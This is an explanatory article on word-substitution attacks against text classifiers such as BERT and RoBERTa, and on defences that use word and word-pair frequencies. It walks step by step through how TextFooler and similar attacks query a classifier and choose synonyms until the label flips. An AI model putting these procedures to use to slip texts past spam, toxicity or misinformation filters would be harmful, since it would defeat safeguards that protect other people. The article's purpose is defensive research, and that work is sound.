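# Using word frequencies to defend text classifiers against word-substitution attacks

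## How word-substitution attacks work and where word counts can help

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of categories, such as spam and legitimate mail, or favourable and unfavourable film reviews. It learns from examples that people have labelled. Given a new text, it computes a confidence score for each category and outputs the category with the highest score. The scores add up to 1, so if there are only two categories, the answer becomes wrong once the correct category's score drops below 0.5.

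A word-substitution attack searches for replacement words that change a classifier's answer but are meant to keep the text's meaning. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) gives an early example. A classifier labelled a short review that complained of "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors" as negative, with 78.0% confidence. The attack replaced each "terrible" with "horrific" or "horrifying", "considered" with "regarded" and "kids" with "youngsters". The classifier then labelled the review positive, with 59.8% confidence.

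The substituted words tend to be rarer than the words they replace, and this difference shows up in simple word counts from a collection of texts (a corpus). Several defences therefore look up how often a word, or a pair of neighbouring words, occurs in a corpus, which takes far less computation than running a neural network. The best-known attacks date from 2018 to 2021, and researchers tested them on classifiers that are small by present standards. The strongest of these classifiers was usually a 110-million-parameter version of BERT, a language model from Google.

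### One attack, step by step

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presents TextFooler, an attack that follows the usual procedure closely enough to serve as an example. The attacker cannot see the classifier's internals or training data, and can only submit texts and see the labels and confidence scores it returns. One review in the paper reads, "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The sentence and its three eventual word replacements are real, but the scores below are invented to make the steps easier to follow.

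Suppose the classifier gives "negative" a score of 0.95. The attacker deletes one word at a time and submits what remains. Without "contrived" the score is 0.70, without "situations" 0.83, without "totally" 0.87. The drop measures how much the word influences the answer:

importance of a word = score of the right label for the full text − score of the right label without the word

If deleting a word flips the label, TextFooler adds the rise in the wrong label's score to that word's importance score. The attacker then ranks the words by importance and skips function words such as "the" and "in", because replacing them would break the grammar.

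"Contrived" is now first on the list, so the attacker builds a substitution set, the possible replacements for that word. TextFooler starts with up to 50 words of similar meaning and drops any that are a different part of speech from the original. It then puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and converts both the new and original sentences into vectors, using a program that places sentences with similar meanings close together. If the two vectors are too far apart, TextFooler drops the candidate. If no candidates remain, it leaves the word unchanged.

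The attacker submits the surviving versions to the classifier. If the classifier mislabels any of them, the search ends and the attacker keeps the mislabeled version closest in meaning to the original. Otherwise the attacker keeps the replacement that lowers the score most and moves to the next word on the list. In our example, "engineered" lowers the score to 0.72, "circumstances" to 0.58 and "fully" to 0.44, which changes the label and ends the attack. The review now says that the characters, "cast in impossibly engineered circumstances, are fully estranged from reality", and people would still see it as negative.

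On one-sentence film reviews averaging 20 words, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. It changed 16.7% of the words and needed 166 queries per review on average. When Jin and colleagues skipped the ranking and changed the same share of words at random, BERT still got 68.3% right, so most of the damage comes from finding the few words the classifier relies on.

Attackers need shortcuts like this ranking because there are too many possible texts to test them all. The review above has eight words worth replacing. With 50 candidates for each, plus the option of leaving the word alone, there are 51⁸ possible versions, or about 46 trillion. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*, point out that the search is independent of how the attacker builds the substitution sets, so any search method can work with any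 source of replacements. For a defence based on word counts, the source probably matters more than the search method, because it determines which rare words can get into the text.

### Where the replacements come from

The oldest source of substitutes is WordNet, a hand-built database from Princeton University that groups English words into sets of synonyms. An attacker looks up a word and takes the other words in its sets. A word with several senses belongs to several sets, and WordNet doesn't show which sense a given sentence uses.

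HowNet labels words with sememes, which linguists define as the smallest units of meaning. It uses about 2,000 of them to label each sense of more than 100,000 English and Chinese words, according to *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019). Words with the same sememes become candidate substitutes for each other.

Word vectors are a third source of substitutes. A program computes these lists of numbers from large amounts of text, and words that appear in similar surroundings get similar vectors. An attacker looking for synonyms may therefore get antonyms, because words like "good" and "bad" appear in much the same surroundings. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (2016) presents a correction for finished vectors, which *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017)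 describes as pulling synonyms together and pushing antonyms apart. An attacker can then use a word's nearest neighbours among the corrected vectors as its substitution set.

All of these lists ignore the sentence around the word. A masked language model, such as BERT in its original form, learns to predict missing words from their context, so it can propose words that fit. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) illustrates the difference with the sentence "The restaurant service was poor". A synonym list might replace "poor" with "broke", while a language model can offer "terrible". But a word that fits the context can still have the wrong meaning. In "the food was good", the model may well suggest replacing "good" with "bad". Attacks of this type therefore need an extra filter, such as a dictionary of antonyms or a minimum similarity between the old sentence and the new one.

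### Six attacks that recur in the literature

The Genetic attack, by Alzantot and colleagues, takes its candidate replacement words from counter-fitted vectors. It keeps a population of altered texts (60 in their experiments). In each round, it mixes the more successful texts word by word and makes one new substitution in each resulting text. It runs for up to 20 rounds.

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren et al., 2019) introduced probability weighted word saliency (PWWS), an attack that uses WordNet. According to the summary in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (2019), PWWS selects the next word to replace by combining the effect of the word's best synonym on the classifier's confidence with the effect of removing the word.

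TextFooler, the attack described above, uses counter-fitted vectors and never revisits a word it has replaced. LocalSearch, by Liu and colleagues, can revisit replaced words. For example, after changing "I love this movie" to "I like this movie", it tries changing "movie" to "film", restoring "love", or replacing "like" with "favor", and keeps whichever single change helps most. *Less is More* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a study of word frequencies in attacks, ran LocalSearch with substitution sets from HowNet.

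The remaining two attacks get their words from BERT. BERT-Attack (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) leaves the original word visible while BERT makes its predictions, which keeps the suggestions closer to that word. Garg and Ramakrishnan's BAE hides the word and fills the gap from context. BAE can also insert new words next to existing ones, which is not strictly substitution.

The source of the replacement words affects the results. Garg and Ramakrishnan attacked a BERT classifier with the positive review "This film offers many delights and surprises". TextFooler produced "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises", and BAE, restricted to replacements, produced "This movie offers enough delights and surprises". Both versions flipped the label to negative. A table of word frequencies would make the TextFooler version easy to detect but would help much less with the BAE version.

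### Measuring attacks and defences

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked texts that a classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after a specified attack. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that succeed. Attackers normally skip texts that the classifier already mislabels.

Take 1,000 film reviews, of which the classifier labels 900 correctly. Its clean accuracy is 90%. An attacker works through those 900 and flips 600. The classifier now has 300 of the 1,000 right, a robust accuracy of 30%, and the attack success rate is 600 out of 900, or 67%. The three numbers hang together:

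robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

By the same arithmetic, BERT's fall from 86.0% to 11.5% under TextFooler means a success rate of about 87%.

Such figures depend heavily on the attacker's settings, so a robust accuracy means little without the attack and its thresholds. Garg and Ramakrishnan reported that BAE, using replacements only, cut BERT's accuracy on Yelp reviews from 95% to 31%, a success rate of roughly 67%. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, measured a success rate of 31.5% for BAE, also with BERT and Yelp. They used only short reviews and required a sentence similarity of at least 0.936, compared with 0.8 in the original experiments. The stricter requirement probably accounts for much of the gap.

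Detectors need other measures, since they decide whether someone has tampered with a text rather than what the text is about. The true-positive rate is the share of attacked texts that a detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of unattacked texts that it flags by mistake. Suppose a detector sees the 600 successfully attacked reviews from the example together with 600 untouched ones, and flags 480 of the attacked reviews and 60 of the untouched ones. Its true-positive rate is 80% and its false-positive rate 10%. Of its 540 alarms, 480 are justified, a precision of 89%. The F1 score combines precision with the true-positive rate:

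F1 = 2 × precision × true-positive rate / (precision + true-positive rate)

Here F1 is 0.84. That figure depends on an even mix of attacked and untouched texts, which is common in experiments but unlikely in a mailbox. If one message in a hundred carried an attack, the same detector would raise 80 correct alarms and 990 false ones for every 10,000 messages, and F1 would drop to 0.14. Anyone running a real filter therefore has reason to check the false-positive rate first.

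### Three places for word counts

Word counts can help limit the substitutions that a defender considers. A likelihood limit allows a substitution only if the resulting wording is not much less probable than the original. "Citations disparate revel" would presumably fail it. A real attacker can ignore the limit, but it helps with training or mathematical guarantees that have to cover every permitted combination of words, because it removes many combinations and leaves those that a plausible text could contain.

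Defenders can also use word counts to rewrite incoming text before the classifier labels it. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes a simple procedure that replaces each word whose frequency is below a threshold with the most frequent word of similar meaning, if that word is more frequent than the original. In the film review from Alzantot and colleagues, this might change "youngsters" back to "kids". The method is used to detect attacks, and the threshold gives the defender some control over how many innocent texts it flags.

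Finally, word frequencies can guide the choice of training examples. Lu and colleagues altered training texts to make their wording less frequent, then trained classifiers on the altered texts with the original labels. This exposes the classifiers to the kind of text that attackers tend to produce.

Word-substitution attacks tend to produce text that is improbable under the classifier's training distribution, meaning the kinds of text its training examples were drawn from and how probable each kind is. Defenders can reduce this mismatch by rewriting the input with more common words or by deliberately training the classifier on rare ones. They could do both, though a classifier that handles rare wording well has less to gain from the rewriting.

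The natural users are people who run filters that others have a motive to evade. Lu and colleagues mention spam filtering and the detection of toxic comments. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) tested misinformation filters in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*. Their attack replaces words with suggestions from a masked language model and can also delete words. It fooled a BERT classifier in 80% to 100% of cases across five misinformation tasks, although human judges found that few of the altered texts they checked had kept their meaning. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) judge in *RTD-Guard* that word-level attacks remain the most prevalent threat to language systems in production.

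Attackers can also misspell words instead of replacing them. DeepWordBug, which does this, fooled the same BERT classifiers from Fazla and colleagues in 23% to 53% of cases. A misspelt word is certainly rare, so word counts can be used to detect it. But a list of synonyms is unlikely to contain it, and the defence would then have nothing to replace it with. A spelling corrector is the better tool for misspellings. An attacker who paraphrases whole sentences can use only common words, and a defence that looks for rare words may then find nothing to correct.

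## Counting words and word pairs to measure how far an attack moves a text

A frequency table lists how often each word or word pair occurs in a chosen corpus. To measure the effect of an attack, a defender looks up every word of the original and altered texts in the table, averages the counts for each text, and subtracts one average from the other. If the average has fallen, the text shows a frequency drop. The result depends on how the defender built the table.

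### Building a frequency table

Lu and colleagues took their counts from the classifier's own training set, and *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* does the same. The advantage is that a count of 0 then means the word never appeared while the classifier was learning its task. But training sets are small. IMDb, a collection of film reviews used in many of these experiments, has 25,000 training reviews, and SST-2, a collection of short extracts from film reviews, has 67,349 training texts. Both lack many ordinary words and an even larger number of ordinary word pairs.

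A general frequency list has fewer gaps. Nguyen-Son, Thao and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Adversarial Sentences by Analyzing Text Complexity*, used the Web 1T 5-gram corpus, which covers about 14 million common words in roughly 95 billion sentences from web pages. A defender can use such a list without the training data. It may also suit classifiers built on BERT, which was pretrained on large amounts of general text that may include words missing from the training set. But a general list doesn't account for the subject of the texts being classified. "Unwatchable" is probably far more common in film reviews than on the web, so a general list could make an unaltered review look odd. The training set therefore seems the better default, with a general list as a supplement when the training set is small.

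The next step is to split the corpus into tokens. The University of Toronto's *Corpora and Smoothing* (2022), a set of lecture slides, defines tokens as occurrences of words or punctuation marks, and types as the different kinds of token. For example, "run" and "runs" could count as one type or two. Merging such forms gives larger counts and fewer zeros, but it hides grammatical mistakes, which many substitutions introduce.

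The incoming text also needs to be split into words by the same rule as the texts used to build the table. The IMDb reviews printed in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions* have lost their apostrophes, so "won't" appears as "won" and "t". In a table built from such texts, "won't" would have a count of 0, and any review containing it would look suspicious.

Many counts will be 0, and 0 has no logarithm. The usual remedy is smoothing, which adds a small constant to every count. Adding 1 is simplest, but Singh (2024), in *Natural Language Processing*, points out that this takes too much probability away from the word pairs that occur, because so many pairs never do. A smaller constant needs tuning on texts set aside for that. Singh also describes backoff, which uses the count of a single word when there is too little data on the pair. Backoff is less useful against attacks, because a pair that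 never occurs may be what the defender is looking for.

The last step is to take logarithms. People who build language models do this because the probability of a sentence is a product of many small numbers. In lecture slides by Jurafsky, a computational linguist at Stanford, the sentence "I want english food" has a probability of only 0.000031. For a long review, the product could become too small for a computer to store. Logarithms avoid this by turning the product into a sum. They also change what an average measures, which matters more here.

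### From single counts to a score for the whole text

An n-gram is a sequence of n neighbouring words, so a text of L words contains L − n + 1 of them. Lu and colleagues define the average n-gram frequency of a text as follows:

average n-gram frequency = sum of the counts of all n-grams in the text / (L − n + 1)

With n = 1 the formula averages unigram frequencies, and with n = 2 it averages bigram frequencies. The effect of a substitution is the new average minus the old one. N-grams that don't contain the replaced word cancel out, so replacing one word in the middle of a text changes only one unigram frequency or two bigram frequencies in the average.

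The formula uses raw counts, so very common words dominate the average. Suppose an attacker changes two words in a 20-word text. The first word appears 10,000 times in the corpus and its replacement 12,000 times; the second appears 500 times and its replacement 0 times. The average count rises by (2,000 − 500) / 20 = 75, so the text seems more typical even though it now contains a word that the corpus lacks.

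Taking logarithms lets the defender compare counts by ratio instead of by difference. If the defender adds 0.5 to each count and takes the natural logarithm, the first replacement contributes +0.18 and the second −6.91, so the average log count falls by 0.34. Averaging log counts is therefore better than averaging raw counts for finding a few strange words in an otherwise normal text. If the defender averaged first and took the logarithm afterwards, common words would still dominate the result.

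Nguyen-Son and colleagues dealt with common words differently, by sorting the words of a sentence by part of speech and calculating a separate mean and variance for each group. Nouns are then compared with nouns, and the huge counts for "the" and "a" don't obscure theirs. This gives a detector more information, but it produces dozens of numbers per sentence instead of one.

### "Impressed" becomes "stunning"

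Replacing a word can raise the word frequency while lowering the frequency of the word pairs around it. Lu and colleagues give the example of a reviewer who doubts that "even very small children will be impressed by this tired retread". The attack replaces "impressed", which occurs 6 times in their corpus, with "stunning", which occurs 22 times. But of the two original pairs, "be impressed" and "impressed by", one occurs once and the other 4 times, while the new pairs, "be stunning" and "stunning by", never occur.

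The full sentence has 16 words and therefore 15 pairs. Its average unigram frequency rises by (22 − 6) / 16 = 1, and its average bigram frequency falls by (1 + 4) / 15 = 0.33. The logarithmic scores point the same way. After adding 0.5 to each count, the changes before averaging are:

single word: ln(22.5 / 6.5) = +1.2

word pairs: ln(0.5 / 1.5) + ln(0.5 / 4.5) = −1.1 − 2.2 = −3.3

A defender who counts only single words would conclude that the sentence has become more ordinary. Counting word pairs reveals the broken grammar, but it probably wouldn't if the defender had merged the different forms of each verb, because "stunning by" would then be counted together with "stunned by", which is a normal phrase.

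The size of the pair score depends heavily on the constant. Adding 1 instead of 0.5 gives −2.3, and adding 0.1 gives −6.1. The sign stays the same, but a threshold tuned with one constant won't work with another. The score is also based on only five occurrences in the whole corpus. In a slightly different sample of reviews, both original pairs might have been missing too, which would have made the score 0.

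### How much rarer the replacements are

*Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions* gives detailed figures for single words. The attacks targeted 2,000 IMDb reviews and all 1,821 SST-2 test sentences. The main classifier was RoBERTa, a version of BERT that Facebook trained for longer and on more text. The experiments used the Genetic attack, PWWS and two simple baselines. The random baseline replaces randomly chosen words with random synonyms from WordNet. The prioritised baseline also picks words at random, but chooses the synonym that most reduces the classifier's confidence.

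The table shows mean natural logarithms of training-set counts. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' means divided by the typical spread of values within the groups. By convention, 0.5 is a moderate effect and 0.8 is a large one. The last two columns leave out replacements that never occur in the training set.

| Texts | Attack | Original words | Replacements | d | Replacements seen in training | d, seen words only |
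|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Random | 7.6 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| IMDb | Prioritised | 7.6 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| IMDb | Genetic | 6.5 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| IMDb | PWWS | 6.9 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.9 |
| SST-2 | Random | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| SST-2 | Prioritised | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| SST-2 | Genetic | 4.4 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| SST-2 | PWWS | 4.8 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 4.0 | 0.4 |

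In terms of counts, PWWS typically replaced an IMDb word that occurred about 1,000 times with one that occurred about 80 times. Frequency drops clearly in every row, and chance is not a plausible explanation for any of these drops. On SST-2, however, much of the drop comes from replacements that don't appear in the training set. Assuming those words entered the averages as 0, they made up nearly half of the Genetic attack's replacements on SST-2, compared with roughly an eighth of PWWS's replacements on IMDb. Among words that the classifier had seen, the effect on SST-2 is only small to moderate. A defender with a small training set may therefore learn almost as much from a list of known words as from the counts.

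These are averages, and a single substitution can replace a word with a more frequent one. In one IMDb review, PWWS changed "check it out" to "stop it out", although "stop" occurs about 690 times and "check" about 490. In the same review, it replaced "good", which occurs about 10,000 times, with "undecomposed".

### Random synonyms lower the frequency even more

The random baseline has the largest frequency drops in the table. On IMDb its d is 1.6, compared with 1.0 for PWWS, but it did far less damage. RoBERTa classified 93.4% of untouched IMDb reviews correctly, 87.3% after random synonym replacement and 41.0% after PWWS.

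Zipf's law, which Lu and colleagues cite, probably explains the drop in frequency. Under this law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so a few words are very common and most are rare. A word in running text is likely to be a common one, so a synonym picked from a dictionary to replace it is likely to be rarer, regardless of who makes the change or why. A student who improves an essay with a thesaurus would produce a similar drop, so a drop alone is weak evidence of an attack.

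Attackers may still favour rare words more than the synonym lists make inevitable. Comparing the two baselines can test this, because they replace words of the same average frequency and differ only in whether they choose a random synonym or the most damaging one. With RoBERTa on IMDb, the most damaging synonyms were no rarer than random ones, and both averaged 4.4 among words seen in training. With an LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads a text word by word, random synonyms also averaged 4.4, but the most damaging ones averaged 3.2. With a CNN, another older network, which scans short runs of words, the most damaging ones averaged 3.9. The older networks seem to have been particularly vulnerable to rare words. RoBERTa's earlier training on general text presumably included many of these words, though the experiments don't test that explanation.

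### The size of the drop depends on who chooses the words

Hauser and colleagues compared four attacks on BERT, using Yelp reviews and AG News, a collection of news items sorted by topic. They reported the median number of times the original and replacement words occur in the training set.

| Attack | Yelp: original → replacement | AG News: original → replacement |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 4,240 → 19 | 736 → 18 |
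| PWWS | 5,715 → 13 | 889 → 24 |
| BAE | 4,601 → 44 | 617 → 4 |
| BERT-Attack | 4,521 → 3,398 | 585 → 344 |

BERT-Attack hardly uses rare words, while BAE's replacements are very rare, even though both attacks get their words from BERT. Hauser and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the attacks' similarity requirements. BERT-Attack's are the loosest of the four, so it can pick common words that change the classifier's answer. The stricter attacks have to choose among closer matches and may rely on words that the classifier doesn't know. If so, word counts help a defender least against the attacks that change a text's meaning most.

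BERT-Attack's substitutions do show up in a different count. Hauser and colleagues also checked which category each word was relatively most frequent in. On Yelp, that was the correct category for 75% of the words that BERT-Attack removed, but for only 36% of those it put in. The replacements are common words, but mostly ones more typical of the wrong kind of review. A defender can't apply this check directly to incoming text, because it requires knowing the correct category in advance.

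People who attack classifiers by hand also tend to avoid rare words. Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022), in *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, analysed 170 attacked IMDb reviews that 43 crowdworkers had written against RoBERTa. The log frequency fell by 0.6 on average, so the typical replacement was a little over half as common as the original word. For TextFooler on the same reviews, it fell by 2.5, making the typical replacement about a twelfth as common. The effect size was 0.2 for the crowdworkers, 0.8 for TextFooler and 0.5 for both BAE and the Genetic attack. The crowdworkers needed only about 11 queries per review. These results come from one small dataset of film reviews, but they suggest that single-word counts would change little when a patient human attacks a text.

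The Genetic attack's effect size on IMDb is 1.3 in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions* but 0.5 here, with the same type of classifier. Here, Mozes and colleagues kept only texts whose sentiment independent judges considered unchanged. That filter may have lowered the effect size by removing many of the strangest replacements, although different attack settings could also have contributed to the difference.

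Rewriting whole sentences can even raise word frequencies. Nguyen-Son and colleagues studied 1,489 film-review sentences that a paraphrasing program had reworded so that a sentiment classifier gave a different answer. The program's words were slightly more common than the human writers' words. In one case it replaced "reactions", which occurs 7 million times in the Web 1T corpus, with "responses", which occurs 19 million times. These paraphrases are not strictly word-substitution attacks, but they show that a defender can't assume altered text will always contain rarer words.

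### Why two words work better than one or four

Lu and colleagues extended the counts from single words to longer sequences. They ran six attacks on 1,000 test texts from IMDb and AG News, against a CNN, an LSTM and BERT. Four of the attacks were the Genetic attack, PWWS, TextFooler and LocalSearch. The fifth searches HowNet substitutes using particle swarm optimisation, which moves a group of candidate texts towards the best ones found so far. The sixth, HotFlip, uses the classifier's internals to choose its replacements.

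For each successful attack, they recorded whether the text's average n-gram frequency fell, rose or stayed the same. The last column below is calculated from the others and leaves out texts with no change.

| Length of sequence | Fell | No change | Rose | Fell, as a share of all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 91.3% | 0.8% | 8.0% | 92% |
| 2 words | 93.5% | 2.6% | 3.9% | 96% |
| 3 words | 87.3% | 10.6% | 2.2% | 98% |
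| 4 words | 72.6% | 26.2% | 1.2% | 98% |

Word pairs cover the most cases. They catch some attacks that single words miss, where the replacement is common in general but doesn't fit its neighbours, as in "stunning by". Counting pairs instead of single words halves the share of texts whose frequency rises after an attack.

Sequences longer than word pairs often appear too rarely in a corpus to give useful counts. Lecture slides from Stanford University note that there are too many possible sentences for any corpus to supply useful counts of whole sentences. The same problem starts to appear with three or four words. If a four-word sequence never appears in the training set, its count is 0, and the count of the sequence that replaces it in an attack is almost certainly 0 too, so the score doesn't change. Lu and colleagues found that in 97% of the cases with no change, neither the old nor the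 new sequence was in the training set.

The last column makes long sequences look more reliable than they are when their counts change. If a four-word sequence occurs in the training set, nearly any replacement will turn it into one that doesn't, so the count falls whether the new word is "stunning" or a good synonym. Lu and colleagues make a similar observation about their training method, which exposes classifiers to substitutions that lower the frequency. They note that with longer sequences, most substitutions qualify, so the choice becomes close to random.

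Lu and colleagues also don't report how often random synonyms lower the pair frequency, and the figures for single words suggest that this rate would be high as well. A rate of 93.5% means that most attacks lower the pair frequency, but it doesn't show that most texts with a lowered pair frequency were attacked. The percentages also record only the direction of the change, so a tiny fall counts as much as a large one. And since Lu and colleagues averaged raw counts, a change to one very common pair can decide the direction for a whole text.

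### What the classifier itself registers

Word counts describe the text without involving the classifier. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *DA³*, instead used a classifier, BERT, to measure the shift in texts altered by BERT-Attack. The texts came from SST-2 and from MRPC, where the task is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing.

The first measure was confidence, the highest score that the classifier gives to any category. Most original texts in both collections had a confidence above 0.9. The attacked texts scored much lower overall, and on MRPC most of them were below 0.6. MRPC has only two categories, so the lowest possible confidence is 0.5 and the classifier was close to undecided on these texts. This is probably partly because such attacks stop as soon as the answer changes, which tends to leave the wrong category only just ahead. An attacker who kept going could presumably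 raise the confidence.

The second measure was the distance between a text and the training data. BERT converts each text into a vector, and Wang and colleagues calculated how far that vector lies from the centre of the training vectors. They used the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much the training vectors vary in each direction:

distance = √((x − μ) Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)ᵀ)

Here x is the vector of the text, μ is the mean of the training vectors and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each component varies and how the components vary together. A change of a given size adds more to the distance in a direction where the training texts vary little than in one where they vary a lot. On SST-2 the attacked texts were clearly further from the mean than the originals. On MRPC the difference was much less obvious, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that distance may not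 always reveal an attack.

Hauser and colleagues found that BERT-Attack's replacements were almost as common as the original words. The two results come from different datasets and can't be compared exactly, but together they suggest that a text can have normal word frequencies and still be unusual to the classifier. Confidence gave the clearer signal on MRPC, while distance worked better on SST-2.

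However, the distance is harder to estimate than a word count. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2022) shows that text vectors often have directions in which the training data barely vary, possibly because some of the numbers in a vector are redundant. The formula in effect divides by that variation, which greatly magnifies small errors. If the smallest variation is around 10⁻¹², an error of about 0.001 in the estimated centre can distort the result by up to roughly a billion.

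## Why classifiers make more mistakes on rare wording

A classifier learns how a word relates to the correct label from the training texts that contain it. If only a few texts contain the word, what the classifier learns depends heavily on chance. An attacker who can try many rare synonyms will probably find one that the classifier has, by chance, learned to associate with the wrong label.

### Two words with the same evidence

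Consider a very simple classifier for film reviews. It gives every word a fixed weight, adds up the weights in a review, and labels the review positive if the total is above 0. If the training set has as many positive reviews as negative ones, a natural weight is the word's log-odds:

log-odds = ln(positive reviews containing the word / negative reviews containing the word)

Suppose one word occurs in 3 positive reviews and 1 negative review, and another in 300 positive and 100 negative ones. Both have log-odds of ln 3 = 1.10, so the classifier treats them as equally strong evidence. But a slightly different sample of reviews could easily have contained the first word in 2 positive and 2 negative reviews, and its weight would then have been 0. The standard error measures how much the log-odds typically vary from sample to sample:

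standard error ≈ √(1 / positive reviews + 1 / negative reviews)

This gives 1.15 for the rare word and 0.12 for the common one. The rare word's weight is about ten times as uncertain, but you can't tell this from the weight alone.

### Picking the worst of ten

Suppose an attacker wants to make a positive review look negative and can replace one of its words with any of ten synonyms. All ten are truly three times as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, so their weights should all be 1.10. The learned weights scatter around that value, and the attacker picks the synonym with the lowest weight. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of the ten weights is on average 1.54 standard errors below the true value.

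| | Rare synonyms (4 reviews each) | Common synonyms (400 reviews each) |
|---|---|---|
| True log-odds | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Standard error | 1.15 | 0.12 |
| Average weight of a random synonym | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Average weight of the most misleading of ten | −0.68 | 0.92 |

A review with a total of 3 gets a score of 95% for "positive". If the attacker replaces three words in this way, rare synonyms lower the total to −2.3, which changes the label, while common ones lower it only to 2.5.

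The calculation also explains why random synonyms do much less damage than an attack, even though they lower word frequencies more. Random rare synonyms have some weights that are too low and others that are too high, and these errors partly cancel out over a whole text, whereas an attacker keeps only the synonyms whose errors push the classifier toward the wrong label.

The normal distribution is a crude approximation for a word with four occurrences, and an exact calculation gives a smaller but still large effect. If a word is truly three times as common in positive reviews and appears in four reviews, there is a 5% chance that most of them are negative and a 21% chance of an even split. Among ten such words, the chance that at least one looks negative is 41%. For words that appear in 400 reviews, that chance is practically zero.

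A well-designed classifier would also pull the weights of rare words towards 0. For example, adding 0.5 to each count lowers the rare word's weight from 1.10 to 0.85 and leaves the common word's almost unchanged. This limits the damage from misleading weights, but it also lets an attacker remove the evidence supplied by "terrible" by replacing it with a very rare synonym, whose weight near 0 contributes almost nothing.

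The attacker gains less when the synonyms' errors are correlated. Synonyms that occur in the same few reviews will have similar errors, which leaves the attacker less variation to exploit. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the gain from 1.54 to 1.09 standard errors. A longer list of synonyms increases the gain, but slowly, with 50 independent candidates giving 2.25 standard errors.

### From word counts to neural networks

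Neural classifiers turn each word into a vector and combine the vectors, rather than storing one weight per word, so what they learn about one word can affect how they treat another. The counting argument therefore only partly applies to them.

The vectors of rare words tend to be poor. In *FRAGE*, Gong, He and colleagues (2018) examined vectors from a translation model and from word2vec, a program that learns vectors from running text. They counted words as rare if they fell outside the most frequent 20% of the vocabulary. More than 90% of the nearest neighbours of rare words were also rare, and most were unrelated to the word. The neighbours of "Peking" included "quickest", "multicellular" and "epigenetic", while "Beijing" ranked 30,938th in closeness.

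All word vectors start close to the same point, and training moves a word's vector when the word appears. Gong and colleagues suggest that this is why the vectors of rare words stay bunched near that point, regardless of meaning. On average, the vectors of popular words moved about twice as far as those of rare words.

The researchers then trained vectors that carried less information about frequency, which raised accuracy on three text-classification datasets by only 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points. Rare words seldom decide the label of an ordinary text, so a classifier can handle them badly and still score well on a normal test set. An attacker can exploit this weakness by putting rare words in the positions that most affect the label.

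However, a neural network can sometimes learn a word from a single example. *Intrinsic Subspace Evaluation of Word Embedding Representations* (2016) describes a test with an artificial language in which 20 words occurred once each. A classifier had to sort these words into two groups by the kind of context they appeared in. It got only half of them right with vectors computed directly from counts, which is no better than guessing, but all 20 right with learned vectors, because training had already grouped the surrounding words by type. Real sentences are much less regular, so this is probably close to the best case.

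A common word can also have a rare meaning. According to *Probing for Semantic Classes* (2019), word vectors represent a meaning well once it occurs more than about 20 times, and less reliably below that. Replacing "poor" with "broke" from a word list can put a common word into a sentence where its usual meaning doesn't fit.

### What a larger training corpus changes

Schick (2019), in *Rare Words*, had BERT complete sentences to test what it had learned about individual words during pretraining. For "A lime is a ...", BERT's top answers were "lime", "lemon" and "fruit". For "A kumquat is a ...", they were "noun", "horse" and "dog".

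One part of the test asked BERT for things related to a given word, such as "pizza" or "sandwich" for "samosa". Schick counted how often each word occurs in a Wikipedia corpus of just under a billion words. For words that occur up to 256 times, BERT's highest-ranked acceptable answer was most often between 64th and 128th. For more than half of the words that occur more often than that, it was in the top 16.

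BERT makes more mistakes on rare wording partly because it splits words it has no vector for into smaller pieces. It splits "unicycle" into "un", "ic", "y" and "cle", which hides the connection with "bicycle". BERT therefore processes a rare substitute as a string of familiar fragments rather than as an unknown word, and these fragments can suggest the wrong meaning.

More training text helps most with the rarest words. Schick and Schütze (2019) gave the same kind of test to the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa in *BERTRAM*. RoBERTa's training corpus is about ten times the size of BERT's. The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first acceptable answer, so a perfect model would score 1. For words with fewer than 10 occurrences in the Wikipedia corpus, BERT scored 0.14 and RoBERTa 0.27. For words with 10 to 100 occurrences, the scores were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.28.

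For a pretrained classifier, how often a word appears in the pretraining corpus matters more than how often it appears in the classifier's own training set. This fits the results in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, where the PWWS attack left RoBERTa with 41.0% accuracy on IMDb, the CNN with 10.2% and the LSTM with 1.6%. RoBERTa is also larger and has a different architecture, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap.

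Current language models are trained on far more text than RoBERTa was, so fewer English words should be rare for them. The argument would still apply to words that remain rare, such as new slang, specialist terms and words from languages with little written text.

### Lowering and raising the frequency at random

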